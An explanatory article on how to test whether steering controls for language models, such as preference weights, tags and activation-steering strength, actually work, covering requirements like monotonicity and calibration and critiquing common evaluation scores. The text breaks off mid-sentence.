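# Testing whether a language model's steering controls work

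## Steering controls and how models are given them

A steering control is an input to a language model, separate from the user's question, whose value should change the model's behavior by a chosen amount. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) built a typical one for their model, MAESTRO, in *Which Preferences to Train On?* Each prompt starts with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by the question. The two qualities conflict because helpfulness calls for thorough answers, while harmlessness calls for safe and polite ones. Swapping the percentages should make the model answer the same question more freely, without any change to its parameters (the learned numbers that make it up). The line is the control, and each value, such as 80/20, is a setting.

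Commercial models have controls too. Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes a setting with five levels from low to max. The setting changes how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) Claude uses on a request. Anthropic calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. On Claude Fable 5.2, the level barely changes the length of the visible reply, and above "high" the gains in capability are uneven. Anthropic advises customers to run a sweep, which means sending the same prompts at a series of settings and measuring the results.

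### What the number means

Preference weights represent the relative importance of objectives. A weight of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness means that a point of harmlessness counts four times as much as a point of helpfulness. It does not mean that 80% of answers should be harmless or that the harmlessness score should be 0.8, though the MAESTRO prompt can easily be read either way.

Unlike a weight, a target value specifies a level to reach, so users can measure how far the output missed. If someone asks for a 7 and gets a 5, the control missed by 2. Lee and colleagues point to two earlier methods, Rewards-in-Context and SteerLM, which write the desired scores into the prompt. To use target values, the developer has to know the range of each score beforehand.

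A category tag names a class of output. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists the options More, Default and Less for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. These tags are ordered, but "More" doesn't specify how much more. Anthropic's effort levels work the same way.

The strength of an added vector is the odd one out, because it acts inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the activation. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, set out the usual recipe. Run the model on prompts that show some quality, such as safe code, and on prompts that show its opposite. Average the activations at one layer over each set, then subtract the second average from the first. The difference is a vector v that points, roughly, from unsafe to safe. While the model answers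 a new prompt, add a multiple of v to its activations h at that layer:

h ← h + αv

The strength setting, α, has no natural unit. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses strength as a fraction of the activation's size, because the same α would have a negligible effect at one layer and an overwhelming one at another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports a similar ratio alongside α for the same reason. Papers also define "steering" differently. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reserves the term for injected vectors, while Lee and colleagues use it for conditioning on a stated preference and explicitly exclude edits to activations.

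Some controls use the same number as both an importance weight and a target score. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to maximise a weighted score and also penalises it when its scores stray too far from the weights, so a weight of 0.8 also acts as a target score of about 0.8.

### Objectives, weighted sums and the Pareto front

An objective is a quality that someone wants to trade against others. To put a number on it, researchers use a reward model, a second model that scores a response on that objective. It learns from pairs in which one response to a prompt x, written y⁺, is preferable to another, y⁻. Training maximises the average of

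log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression grows as the better response pulls ahead. Only the difference between the scores enters it, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. A reward of 3 therefore means little by itself, and two reward models need not share a scale.

The weighted sum turns several scores into one. With two objectives it is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Suppose that four versions of a model have these average scores:

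| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Sum at 0.8/0.2 | Sum at 0.5/0.5 | Sum at 0.2/0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| D | 2 | 8 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 6.8 |

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Radulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition of dominance, in which one outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. B dominates C, so C is not the best outcome at any weighting. Nothing dominates A, B or D, so those three make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

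The example also shows that a weight is only loosely tied to a result. B wins at every harmlessness weight between 2/7 and 5/7, so a user who moves the setting from 0.3 to 0.7 sees no change in behaviour, even though the control is working. Doubling every helpfulness score leaves the answers in the same order of helpfulness, but it can change which answer wins. At 0.8/0.2, the sums become 7.6 for A and 8.0 for B, and the winner changes because the effect of a weight depends on the scores it multiplies.

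He et al. trained agents on a toy task in which an agent can fish or gather wood. They used weighted sums of the two rewards, with weights from 0.1/0.9 to 0.9/0.1, and one objective dominated the solutions. They count this as a failure to follow the preferences, which is correct if the weights are targets for the mix of fish and wood. But if the weights represent the importance of each objective, strongly favoring one may simply maximize the weighted sum.

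Nobody has the table for a real model, because there are too many possible versions to list. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) notes that the true Pareto front is unknown and depends on the training procedure. Researchers estimate it from the models they can afford to train.

### Building a control that takes weights

The most direct method is to train a separate model for each setting. The developer fixes the weights and trains the model to score highly on the weighted sum, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards responses that a reward model scores well. The multi-objective version is called MORLHF. Because each model is trained for one trade-off, the set serves as a per-weight baseline, an estimate of the best achievable result at each setting. The number of training runs grows quickly with the number of objectives.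 With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives need 11 models, three need 66 and four need 286. Lee and colleagues used about 102 GPU hours to train the 11 models for one pair of objectives, against about 9 for their single model that takes the weights as input.

Rame and colleagues cut the cost by averaging parameters. They train one specialist per objective, all from the same starting model, and then average the specialists' parameters in proportion to the user's weights:

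θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂

The result is an ordinary single model. The method relies on the working hypothesis that, on every objective, the averaged model scores at least as well as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. Even where that holds, the average can miss the best compromise. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two parameters in which one reward peaks at (1, 1) and the other at (3, −1). With equal weights, averaging gives (2, 0), where the weighted reward is −3.5. The best point is (2, −0.6), where it is −2.6. Averaging the peaks misses this point because it ignores steepness, and the second reward falls off four times as steeply as the first along the second parameter. *Bone Soups* instead trains each specialist on a mixture of rewards that favours one objective, then averages those models.

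The specialists can also stay separate and vote on each token. This is multi-objective decoding, or MOD, from Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. At every step each specialist assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the system picks the token s with the largest value of

π₁(s)^w₁ × π₂(s)^w₂

Suppose the harmless specialist gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.7 and "Sure" 0.1, while the helpful one gives them 0.1 and 0.6. With a weight of 0.8 on the harmless specialist and 0.2 on the helpful one, "Sorry" scores about 0.47 and "Sure" about 0.14. With the weights reversed, "Sorry" falls to about 0.15 and "Sure" rises to about 0.42. The specialists must share a tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens, and all of them must run for each token of the reply.

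The last method trains one model to take the weights as part of its input. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, draw a random set of weights at each training step, write it in front of the prompt and have the model produce two responses. Reward models score both without seeing the weights. The response with the higher weighted sum of scores counts as the preferred one, and an update makes it more probable relative to the other. After many such steps, the model should have learned to adjust its responses to the weights. Lee and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead, and more often draw the weights on which the current model does worst. Running such a model takes no more compute than running any other, and a user can enter any weights, but only testing can show whether 0.73 produces anything different from 0.7.

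### Conditional training

Tags and target values usually come from conditional training, in which a model learns from examples labelled with their score or attribute. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) split training documents into sentences or lines and scored each piece automatically, for instance by using a classifier to estimate how likely it was to be toxic. They put a "good" marker before pieces that scored at or above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest, then trained the model to predict all of the text, including the markers. To get clean text, they prompt the model with the "good" marker. Unlike filtering, which discards the bad text, this method lets the model learn from it and learn to distinguish it from the good. Replacing the two markers with scores gives a control that takes a target value. Weight-reading models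 receive a higher reward in training for responses that suit the setting, but conditional training only teaches a model which text tends to follow which label, so testing is needed to show whether asking for a label produces the corresponding behaviour.

### What a claim of steerability asserts

He and colleagues define controllability, another word for steerability, as systematic variation of behaviour in response to the user's preferences, with outputs consistent with those preferences. A prompt and a setting determine a probability distribution over responses, from which the model usually draws one at random. For each setting w, J(w) is an objective's average score over many responses to many prompts. A claim that a model is steerable is a claim about J across the whole range of settings and over the prompts that users actually send.

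OpenAI illustrates the warmth control with one answer at More and one at Less, both to a request for tips on preparing for a job interview. It says the cooler answer should be as long and complete as the warmer one. In this pair, however, the cooler answer tells the user to research the company and confirm the logistics, and the warmer one mentions neither. Perhaps raising the warmth removes content as a side effect, or perhaps two answers at the same setting would have differed as much. The pair is good documentation, but two outputs are too few to show whether the warmth setting affects completeness.

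Lee and colleagues print three answers to a question about which animals one can hunt for fun. With no weight on harmlessness, the model lists animals. At 0.5 it lists them and adds advice about local laws and licences, and at 1 it refuses. Without the middle answer, the other two would fit a model that switches between only two behaviours at 0.95 as well as one that shifts gradually. Their actual evaluation sweeps through eleven weights.

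Testing only the lowest and highest settings can also mislead about the direction of the change. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that as the strength of an added vector rises, the probability of most tokens climbs to a peak and then falls. They found the same pattern in experiments on real language models. If a behaviour follows such a curve, a middle setting can show more of it than either extreme. Even a well-chosen strength that shifts the behaviour a lot may damage the model's other abilities. Raj picked strengths that appeared to lower accuracy on three capability benchmarks by at most one percentage point. On fresh data, only 37.5% of those choices still moved the behaviour and stayed within that limit.

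## Four requirements for a working control

A user can expect a working control to meet four requirements. As before, J(w) is the average score for a quality at setting w.

- Monotonicity: raising the setting never lowers the quality it controls, so J(w′) ≥ J(w) whenever w′ is higher than w.
- Calibration: every setting produces the score, or the trade-off, that it asks for.
- Coverage: for every outcome on the Pareto front, at least one setting produces it.
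- Absence of collapse: settings that ask for different outcomes produce different outcomes.

A set of preference weights specifies the outcome with the highest weighted sum. When neighbouring sets of weights share the same best outcome, as many did in the earlier table, a model that gives the same answer for each has not collapsed.

Papers tend to draw fewer distinctions. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists two goals, Pareto optimality and controllability. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) divides controllability into predictability and distinguishability. An agent is predictable if its results depend on the weights in a structured way, and distinguishable if different weights lead to measurably different results. Predictability is close to monotonicity, and distinguishability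 to absence of collapse.

### Four models on the same sweep

Suppose a tester sweeps through five harmlessness weights and happens to know the best outcome at each. The table lists those outcomes and the results from four imaginary models, with harmlessness first in each pair. (The models have nothing to do with versions A to D in the earlier table.)

| Harmlessness weight | Best outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
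|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | (10, 0) | (4, 9) | (7, 7) |
| 0.25 | (4, 9) | (4, 9) | (9, 4) | (4, 9) | (7, 7) |
| 0.5 | (7, 7) | (7, 7) | (7, 7) | (4, 9) | (7, 7) |
| 0.75 | (9, 4) | (9, 4) | (4, 9) | (9, 4) | (7, 7) |
| 1 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (9, 4) | (7, 7) |

Model A meets all four requirements. Model B reaches every best outcome and never repeats itself, so it meets the coverage and collapse requirements, but it becomes less harmless when the user asks for more harmlessness. It is the easiest of the faulty models to repair, because a user who noticed the problem could enter 1 − w instead of w.

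C produces only two different outcomes. Changing the setting never moves the outcome in the wrong direction, and the outcome is exactly right at 0.25 and 0.75. At the other three settings C returns the wrong trade-off, and it reaches only two of the five best outcomes.

D produces the same outcome at every setting of the control. That outcome is good, and nothing beats it at 0.5. D also passes the monotonicity test, because its score is constant and so never falls. The test is therefore of little use unless the tester also checks for collapse.

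None of the four fails on calibration alone, but a model could. If the front were smoother, with a different best outcome for every weight, a model could treat each weight w as w². Every outcome would still be available, in the right order and at its own setting. But a user who entered 0.5 would get (4, 9), the outcome for 0.25, and would have to enter about 0.71 to get (7, 7), the correct outcome for 0.5.

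### Scoring the four models

Here are four scores that researchers use, applied to the same sweep. Higher is better for the first three. The fourth is the gap between the best and worst weighted reward, where lower is supposedly better.

| Model | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Inner product score | Rank correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 8.5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 65 | 3.5 | −1 | 7 |
| C | 56 | 8.0 | 0.87 | 2.5 |
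| D | 49 | 7.0 | undefined | 0 |

The row for C shows how each score works.

With two objectives, hypervolume is an area. The outcome (4, 9) dominates a rectangle 4 wide and 9 high, which is 36. The outcome (9, 4) adds the strip from 4 to 9, which is 5 wide and 4 high, or 20, for a total of 56.

The inner product score weights the rewards at each setting by that setting's weights. At 0 it is 0 × 4 + 1 × 9 = 9. At 0.25 it is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 9 = 7.75, and at 0.5 it is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5. At 0.75, where the outcome changes to (9, 4), it is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 4 = 7.75, and at 1 it is 9. The average of the five is 8.0.

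Spearman's rank correlation compares the settings, numbered 1 to 5, with the ranks of their harmlessness scores. The scores are 4, 4, 4, 9 and 9, and tied scores share their average rank, so the ranks are 2, 2, 2, 4.5 and 4.5. Subtracting the mean rank of 3 leaves −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 for the settings and −1, −1, −1, 1.5, 1.5 for the scores. The products of the pairs add up to 7.5, and the squares add up to 10 for the settings and 7.5 for the scores. The correlation is 7.5 / √(10 × 7.5) = 0.87.

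The gap is C's highest weighted reward minus its lowest, 9 − 6.5 = 2.5.

### Where the scores go wrong

Hypervolume is the same for A and B because the calculation uses only the set of outcomes, not the settings that produced them. It can also miss gaps in coverage. The extreme outcomes (0, 10) and (10, 0) add no area when hypervolume is measured from (0, 0), because each makes a rectangle with no width or no height. A model that reached neither would still score 65.

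Trained agents can also score higher on hypervolume while following the weights less closely. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to divide resources in a simulated city according to a set of weights. They also computed an ordering score, a rank correlation between weights and results, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On each of their three largest problems, the network with the highest hypervolume had the lowest ordering score. On one of them, that network had more than four times the hypervolume of the simplest network, but its ordering score was 0.54, compared with 0.82 for the simplest network.

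De las Heras Molins and colleagues also included agents that never see the weights. In a team battle game, one of these agents had a hypervolume of 1.33, compared with 0.37 for the agent that took weights, so anyone choosing by hypervolume would have picked an agent with no working control.

The inner product score mixes how well a model follows the user's setting with its general quality, although it does separate A from B and ranks the four models sensibly. D's output doesn't depend on the user's setting, yet D scores 7.0 out of a possible 8.5. If A had trained less well and lost two points of weighted reward at every setting, it would score 6.5 and rank below D, even though only A could be steered.

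Rank correlation barely penalises C, even with a finer sweep. A switch that flips halfway scores 0.87 over ten settings and about the same over a thousand. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the change. If D's harmlessness rose from 7.00 to 7.04 in steps of 0.01, its correlation would go from undefined to 1. Real models rarely give exactly the same average twice, so a tester is more likely to see small changes like these than a constant score like D's.

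A perfect order also doesn't measure how good the outcomes are. He and colleagues compared four methods on humour and helpfulness. Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of specialist models, got a perfect rank correlation but the lowest hypervolume, 6.1 against 14.2 for their own method. They stress that higher rewards do not always mean better control, and report separate scores for quality, obedience and diversity.

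The gap ranks D first, C second and A third. Lee and colleagues, who report this measure, warn that it can be small when a model ignores the preference. Even a perfect model would have a nonzero gap here, because the best possible weighted reward is 10 at the ends of the sweep and 7 in the middle. D's gap is zero partly because its two scores happen to be equal. A model that always returned (4, 9) would have a gap of 5.

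Faults like those of B, C and D occur in practice, sometimes on only one objective. In a version of the game Snake, de las Heras Molins and colleagues gave one agent separate weights for eating food, eating the remains of other snakes and avoiding collisions. The rank correlation between weight and reward was 0.96 for collisions, so that weight worked well. It was −0.16 for food and −0.66 for remains, so the agent tended to collect less reward from remains when their weight was higher. The average of the three correlations is about 0.05, which doesn't show that one control works well and another has the opposite of its intended effect.

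Xie and colleagues found something close to D when they steered a fixed summarisation model with a second model that adjusts its word choices. The outcomes stayed in a small cluster however strongly the second model steered. *MATO* (2026) describes a milder case. Its experiments varied the weight on helpfulness against humour from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2. Putting the weights in the prompt of a model not trained for the task gave high rewards but a badly spread front, while methods that trained models for the trade-off gave a smooth one.

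### Which requirements apply to which control

All four requirements apply to preference weights, but coverage matters only where the objectives conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained separate models at several weights for each of seven pairs of objectives. In one dataset with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness favoured different responses in under 3% of comparisons. Training improved both qualities at every weight, so one model could serve everyone and there was little trade-off to cover. When the second objective was brevity, the objectives disagreed in 77% of comparisons, and changing the weights produced a clear trade-off.

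Tsoi and Dönmez found that the disagreement rate doesn't reliably show whether a control is needed. On a second dataset, rated by GPT-4, the rates were only 16% to 19%, yet the second objective got worse at every weight. Much of the apparent conflict came from long, repetitive answers, and both scores rose when they blocked the repetition. Before faulting a control for poor coverage, a tester should therefore check that the trade-off appears in the model's outputs and that length isn't causing it.

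Lee and colleagues had the opposite problem with summaries, when they traded off stating the main point against staying faithful to the original text. The two reward models' scores were almost independent. Many settings did worse than another setting on one score without doing better on the other, and there was little trade-off to trace.

Calibration is the central requirement for target values, because the setting specifies the correct result. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) defines miscalibration as too much or too little change in the requested direction, and counts changes in other qualities separately, as side effects. For example, a model asked to make a text slightly longer may double its length, which is miscalibration, or may also make it more formal, which is a side effect.

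It is fair to require calibration only at targets that some response could reach. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) gives the example of a request to summarise *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness at 10 and verbosity at 1. There may be no summary that helpful and that short, in which case a model trained on target scores may respond unpredictably. Coverage means something different when the target is a single quality, such as reading level. There is then no trade-off and so no front, and the tester instead checks that the control reaches the whole range of attainable levels.

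The requirement to cover the front doesn't apply to a two-valued tag, such as the "good" and "bad" markers from conditional training. For such a tag, monotonicity means that "good" gives better text than "bad", and collapse means that both give the same text. Calibration still applies if a threshold defines the tag, in which case most of the text produced with "good" should score above the threshold.

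With ordered tags such as Less, Default and More, a tester can check that the levels differ and follow the right order, but checking calibration requires an agreed size for each step. In their own prompts, Chang and colleagues used "slightly" for changes below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and "much" for changes above 0.5, then scored the results in the same bands. They still expected some miscalibration because nobody had told the models what the words meant. Some tags have no single order. Xie and colleagues mention the modes that Bing AI offered, "More Accurate", "More Balanced" and "More Creative". The natural check for these is whether each mode does best on the quality in its name.

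Calibration doesn't apply to the strength of an added vector unless the developer publishes a scale that links strengths to results. Monotonicity applies only up to some maximum strength, which theory alone can't determine. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed, the total probability of the target concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, even though the probabilities of most single tokens peak. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), however, reports tests of whole responses at strengths from 1 to 20 on a range of personas. The target trait usually peaked at a low to moderate strength and then faded, while coherence fell towards zero. A few traits, mostly matters of formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering. A developer should therefore state the range over which the control works, and a tester should test for monotonicity only within that range.

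Collapse applies to strengths as well, and J can hide it because J is an average. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the strength at which an automated judge's scores averaged 30 out of 100. Low strengths hardly changed the responses, and high ones reduced them to nonsense. In between, most responses were either largely on topic or completely derailed, so the average of 30 came from a mix of good and ruined answers, few of which scored near 30 themselves.

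## Whether behaviour moves in the requested direction

A tester checks monotonicity by comparing the order of the settings in a sweep with the order of their average scores. Researchers make this comparison in several ways, and at least one published measure gives a perfect score to a control that does nothing.

### Ranks and pairs

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, looks at every pair of settings. A pair is concordant if the higher setting produced the higher score, and discordant if it produced the lower one. With n settings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

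τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose a control's five settings, from lowest to highest, produce scores that rank 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. Two of the ten pairs are discordant, so Kendall's τ is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. A second control, whose scores rank 1, 2, 5, 3, 4, also has two discordant pairs and therefore the same τ. Spearman's correlation, explained in the last section, is 0.8 for the first control and 0.7 for the second. The second value is lower because Spearman's correlation squares the distance between each score's rank and its proper place, and the 5 in the second list is two places too early.

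As the last section showed, Spearman's coefficient ignores the size of a change, so scores of 1, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 50 at increasing weights get a perfect 1. De las Heras Molins and colleagues therefore oversell it when they recommend it to anyone who expects "some proportionality" as well as a reward that rises with the weight. They recommend Kendall's coefficient to anyone who expects only the rise. Neither coefficient distinguishes a tiny reversal, which may be noise, from a large one. Each also describes a single objective, so a control with three weights needs three coefficients.

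In *Bone Soups*, Xie and colleagues score the objectives together instead. They compare every pair of settings, and a pair passes only if each objective's reward moved in the same direction as its weight. The score is the share of pairs that pass. With two objectives, a score of 1 also guarantees that no setting in the sweep dominates another. If one setting beat another on both objectives, one of the two rewards would have moved against its weight, and the pair would have failed.

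The formula has a flaw that appears only with three or more objectives. It compares signs, so when two settings have the same weight on an objective, they count as correct only if they produce exactly the same reward on it, which real averages almost never do. Xie and colleagues use a grid of 66 settings for three objectives, with weights in steps of 0.1. Of the 2,145 pairs of settings, 660 share a weight on one objective, so even a perfect control would score no more than about 0.69. They tabulate the score only for two objectives at a time, where no two settings share a weight, so the problem doesn't arise.

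Jiang and colleagues compute their ordering score, the rescaled rank correlation from the last section, by raising the weight on one objective from 0 to 1 and dividing the remaining weight at random among the others. They average over many such sweeps and over all the objectives. The rescaling makes poor results look better than they are, because a score of 0.5 means no correlation. On one of their resource-allocation problems, a method called PSL reached 92% of the ideal hypervolume with an ordering score of 0.65, which corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.29. Their own agent reached 90% with a score of 0.92, or a correlation of about 0.83.

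Two details of the published algorithm matter more than the scale. If an objective's reward never changes during a sweep, the algorithm gives that sweep a score of 1. Otherwise, it correlates the rewards with a sorted copy of themselves rather than with the weights, so long flat stretches don't lower the score. Model D from the last section, which gave the same output at every setting, would get a perfect ordering score, as would model C, which had only two outputs. Jiang and colleagues offer the score only as a supplement to other measures.

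### One agent that reads the weights and two that do not

De las Heras Molins and colleagues asked which measures would reveal that a control was missing. They trained three agents in each of three games. The first takes the weights as input, and the second has the same multi-objective design without that input. The third uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a single reward. In Tetris the objectives are clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them. In MOBA, the team battle game from the last section, they are gaining experience, destroying towers and staying alive. In Snake they are again food, remains and collisions. Each agent then played at 30 evenly spaced sets of weights. The second and third agents ignore the weights, so they repeated the same behaviour 30 times.

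| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Reads the weights | 0.43 | 5.82 | 0.72 |
| Tetris | Same design, no weights | 0.12 | 5.71 | 0.65 |
| Tetris | PPO | 0.13 | 5.68 | 0.65 |
| Snake | Reads the weights | 1.02 | 1.97 | 0.78 |
| Snake | Same design, no weights | 0.31 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| Snake | PPO | 1.17 | 1.99 | 0.78 |
| MOBA | Reads the weights | 0.37 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
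| MOBA | Same design, no weights | 0.34 | 1.65 | 0.76 |
| MOBA | PPO | 1.33 | 2.31 | 0.79 |

Higher is better in every column. The steerable agent ranks first on hypervolume and expected utility only in Tetris. For each set of weights, expected utility uses the best outcome found anywhere in the sweep, regardless of which setting produced it.

Cosine similarity compares each set of weights with the rewards it produced, using the angle between the two lists. It equals 1 when they are in proportion. The steerable agent scores highest in Tetris and MOBA, by modest margins, and ties with PPO in Snake. The margins are small because an agent can score well without responding to the weights. Weights and normalised rewards are never negative, so the angle between them never exceeds 90 degrees. An agent that always earned equal rewards on three objectives would score between 0.58 and 1 at every setting.

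On a fourth measure, sparsity, the steerable agent did stand out in all three games, but with the worst score of the three agents. Sparsity is the average squared gap between neighbouring outcomes. Researchers usually want it low, but an agent whose outcomes hardly vary also scores low, because the gaps between them are small.

The results in the table support these measures more than the paper's conclusion suggests. The steerable agent beats its counterpart without the weight input on all three measures in all three games. The failures come from the comparison with PPO, which is better at Snake and MOBA. So the measures respond to a working control, but a difference in skill can easily hide its effect. Anyone choosing between two systems built in different ways faces the same problem.

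The rank correlations are much more informative about the steerable agent. In Tetris they are 0.874 for clearing lines, 0.733 for dropping and 0.695 for rotating, so all three weights work. In MOBA they are 0.737 for experience, 0.520 for staying alive and 0.056 for towers. With 30 settings, chance produces a correlation beyond 0.36 in either direction about one time in twenty, so the tower weight has no detectable effect. By the same standard, Snake's −0.160 for food could be due to chance, but its −0.655 for remains is far too strong for that.

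The researchers trained 30 agents of each kind and evaluated only the best run, so the results don't show how much the correlations vary between training runs. They also give no correlations for the two agents without weights, because those agents' rewards barely varied. A tester can identify those agents by their low spread in rewards. On a noisier task, an agent that ignored the weights would get some small random correlation instead of a blank, and a tester would need the spread to interpret it.

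Unlike a sweep, another test changed the weights in the middle of a Tetris game. For 500 steps the agent played with equal weights on clearing lines and dropping pieces, and none on rotation. Then all the weight moved to rotation. After a short lag, the agent began rotating pieces much more often. This was only one game, but the switch rules out the explanation that the agent's behaviour changed only because it met different situations at different settings.

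### Better summaries in a worse order

The same split between quality and order appears in language models. Xie and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write one-sentence summaries of Reddit posts, trading faithfulness to the post against a general score for human preference. They tested four methods at eleven settings. Rewards-in-Context, which writes target scores into the prompt, had the highest hypervolume (1.23, against 1.12 for their own method) and the highest inner product score (2.03, against 1.89). But its pairwise score was 0.82, while the other three scored 1.

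Eleven settings make 55 pairs, so a score of 0.82 means 45 pairs passed and 10 failed. Six of the 11 settings were on the front of the method's own results. A setting on that front dominated each of the other five, which accounts for at least five of the ten failures. A user who had chosen one of those five could have improved both qualities by moving the control, but wouldn't have known which way to move it.

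Whether that matters depends on the user. A developer who tries all eleven settings and then sticks with one may well be better off with Rewards-in-Context, whose summaries scored higher. Someone who adjusts the control while working, and expects each change to have the requested effect, is better off with one of the other methods.

A method's settings can all lie on the Pareto front even when some are in the wrong order. When Xie and colleagues traded helpfulness against harmlessness, all 11 settings of Rewarded Soups were on its front, but its pairwise score was 0.84 because nine of the 55 pairs failed. Since no setting dominated another, the setting with the higher weight on helpfulness in each failed pair must have given less helpfulness and more harmlessness.

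A low score isn't always caused by a faulty control. On a question-answering task, Xie and colleagues also scored the usual baseline, a separate model trained for each set of weights. For factuality against completeness, these models scored 0.33, which is what one correct pair out of three would give. They have no shared control that could be faulty, so the training is the more likely cause. Xie and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as unstable, and they repeated their main comparison with three random seeds.

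### When a perfect optimiser is monotone

All of these measures treat perfect order as the ideal, which is not always right for preference weights. A model that maximises the weighted reward perfectly can still show less of a quality when the weight on that quality goes up.

Let J be the list of mean rewards that the model earns at weights w, and J′ the list at weights w′. Write w·J for the weighted sum. A perfect optimiser gives each set of weights the best weighted sum available, so neither setting would gain by taking the other's outcome:

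w·J ≥ w·J′  and  w′·J′ ≥ w′·J

Adding these and moving everything to one side gives

(w − w′)·(J − J′) ≥ 0

When the weights change from one setting to another, the sum of each weight's change multiplied by the change in its reward should not be negative. If it is, swapping the two settings' outcomes would raise their total weighted reward, so at least one setting has the wrong outcome.

With two objectives, perfect optimisation guarantees more than that. Let the weights be s and 1 − s at one setting and s′ and 1 − s′ at the other, with s higher than s′. Let a be the gain in the first reward on moving from s′ to s, and b the gain in the second. The two starting inequalities become

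s·a + (1 − s)·b ≥ 0  and  s′·a + (1 − s′)·b ≤ 0

Multiplying the left inequality by 1 − s′ and the right one by 1 − s, then subtracting, cancels b and leaves (s − s′)·a ≥ 0, so a can't be negative. With two objectives and an exact optimiser, raising an objective's weight never lowers its reward, so it is fair to test each objective separately.

With a third objective, the guarantee can fail. Suppose only two outcomes are possible, with rewards (2, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 0). At weights (0.4, 0, 0.6) they are worth 0.8 and 1.2, so the optimiser picks (3, 0, 0). At weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) they are worth 2.5 and 1.5, so it picks (2, 3, 0). The weight on the first objective has risen from 0.4 to 0.5, but its reward has fallen from 3 to 2, even though the optimiser picked the better outcome both times. This happens because most of the weight taken from the third objective, where both outcomes score 0,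 went to the second, where (2, 3, 0) scores 3 and (3, 0, 0) scores 0. The joint inequality still holds, since 0.1 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 + (−0.6) × 0 is 1.4.

Raising one weight while keeping the others in fixed proportion to each other solves this problem. The remaining objectives then act as one combined objective, so the proof for two objectives applies. Sweeps that spread the weights across all possible combinations don't keep those proportions fixed, so even a perfect agent might not reach a correlation of 1 on them.

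In *PROMO*, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) tested a controller for a four-legged robot, with separate weights for following commands, keeping the body stable and saving energy. Across 100 sets of weights in simulation, the Spearman correlations for the three objectives averaged 0.843. They attribute the scatter around each upward trend to variation in the other two weights. When they used only four settings, one balanced and one favouring each objective, the same controller scored 0.662, against 0.492 for an earlier method. For each objective, two of the four settings have the same low weight, and that tie alone caps the coefficient at about 0.95. The correlation therefore depends on the settings tested as well as the control, so comparing 0.843 from one paper with 0.7 from another means little unless the settings match.

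The robot also shows that whether a control passes can depend on how it is scored. On real hardware, each of the three specialised settings improved its own main measurement over the balanced setting at every speed tested, with five trials per condition, but the size of the improvement varied widely. The stability setting cut the robot's peak tilt by 59% in fast walking but only 9% in slow walking, where it also left a large error in the robot's velocity. The control would therefore pass if stability were measured by tilt, but might fail if it were measured by steady speed.

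In Snake, the weight on eating remains correlates negatively with the reward for eating them. This doesn't by itself prove that the agent was badly trained, because the game has three objectives. A stricter check is to put all the weight on one objective, where a perfect optimiser must score at least as well on that objective as at any other setting. If the reward for remains is lower there than at another setting, the presence of other objectives can't explain it. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect the design of the rewards, which do differ greatly in size. Eating remains earns 0.01, while a collision carries a penalty of 1.

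### What a penalty does to the order

Language models bring a complication that can reverse the order even with two objectives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and Xie and colleagues' training objective has one. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a strength β. The model then maximises

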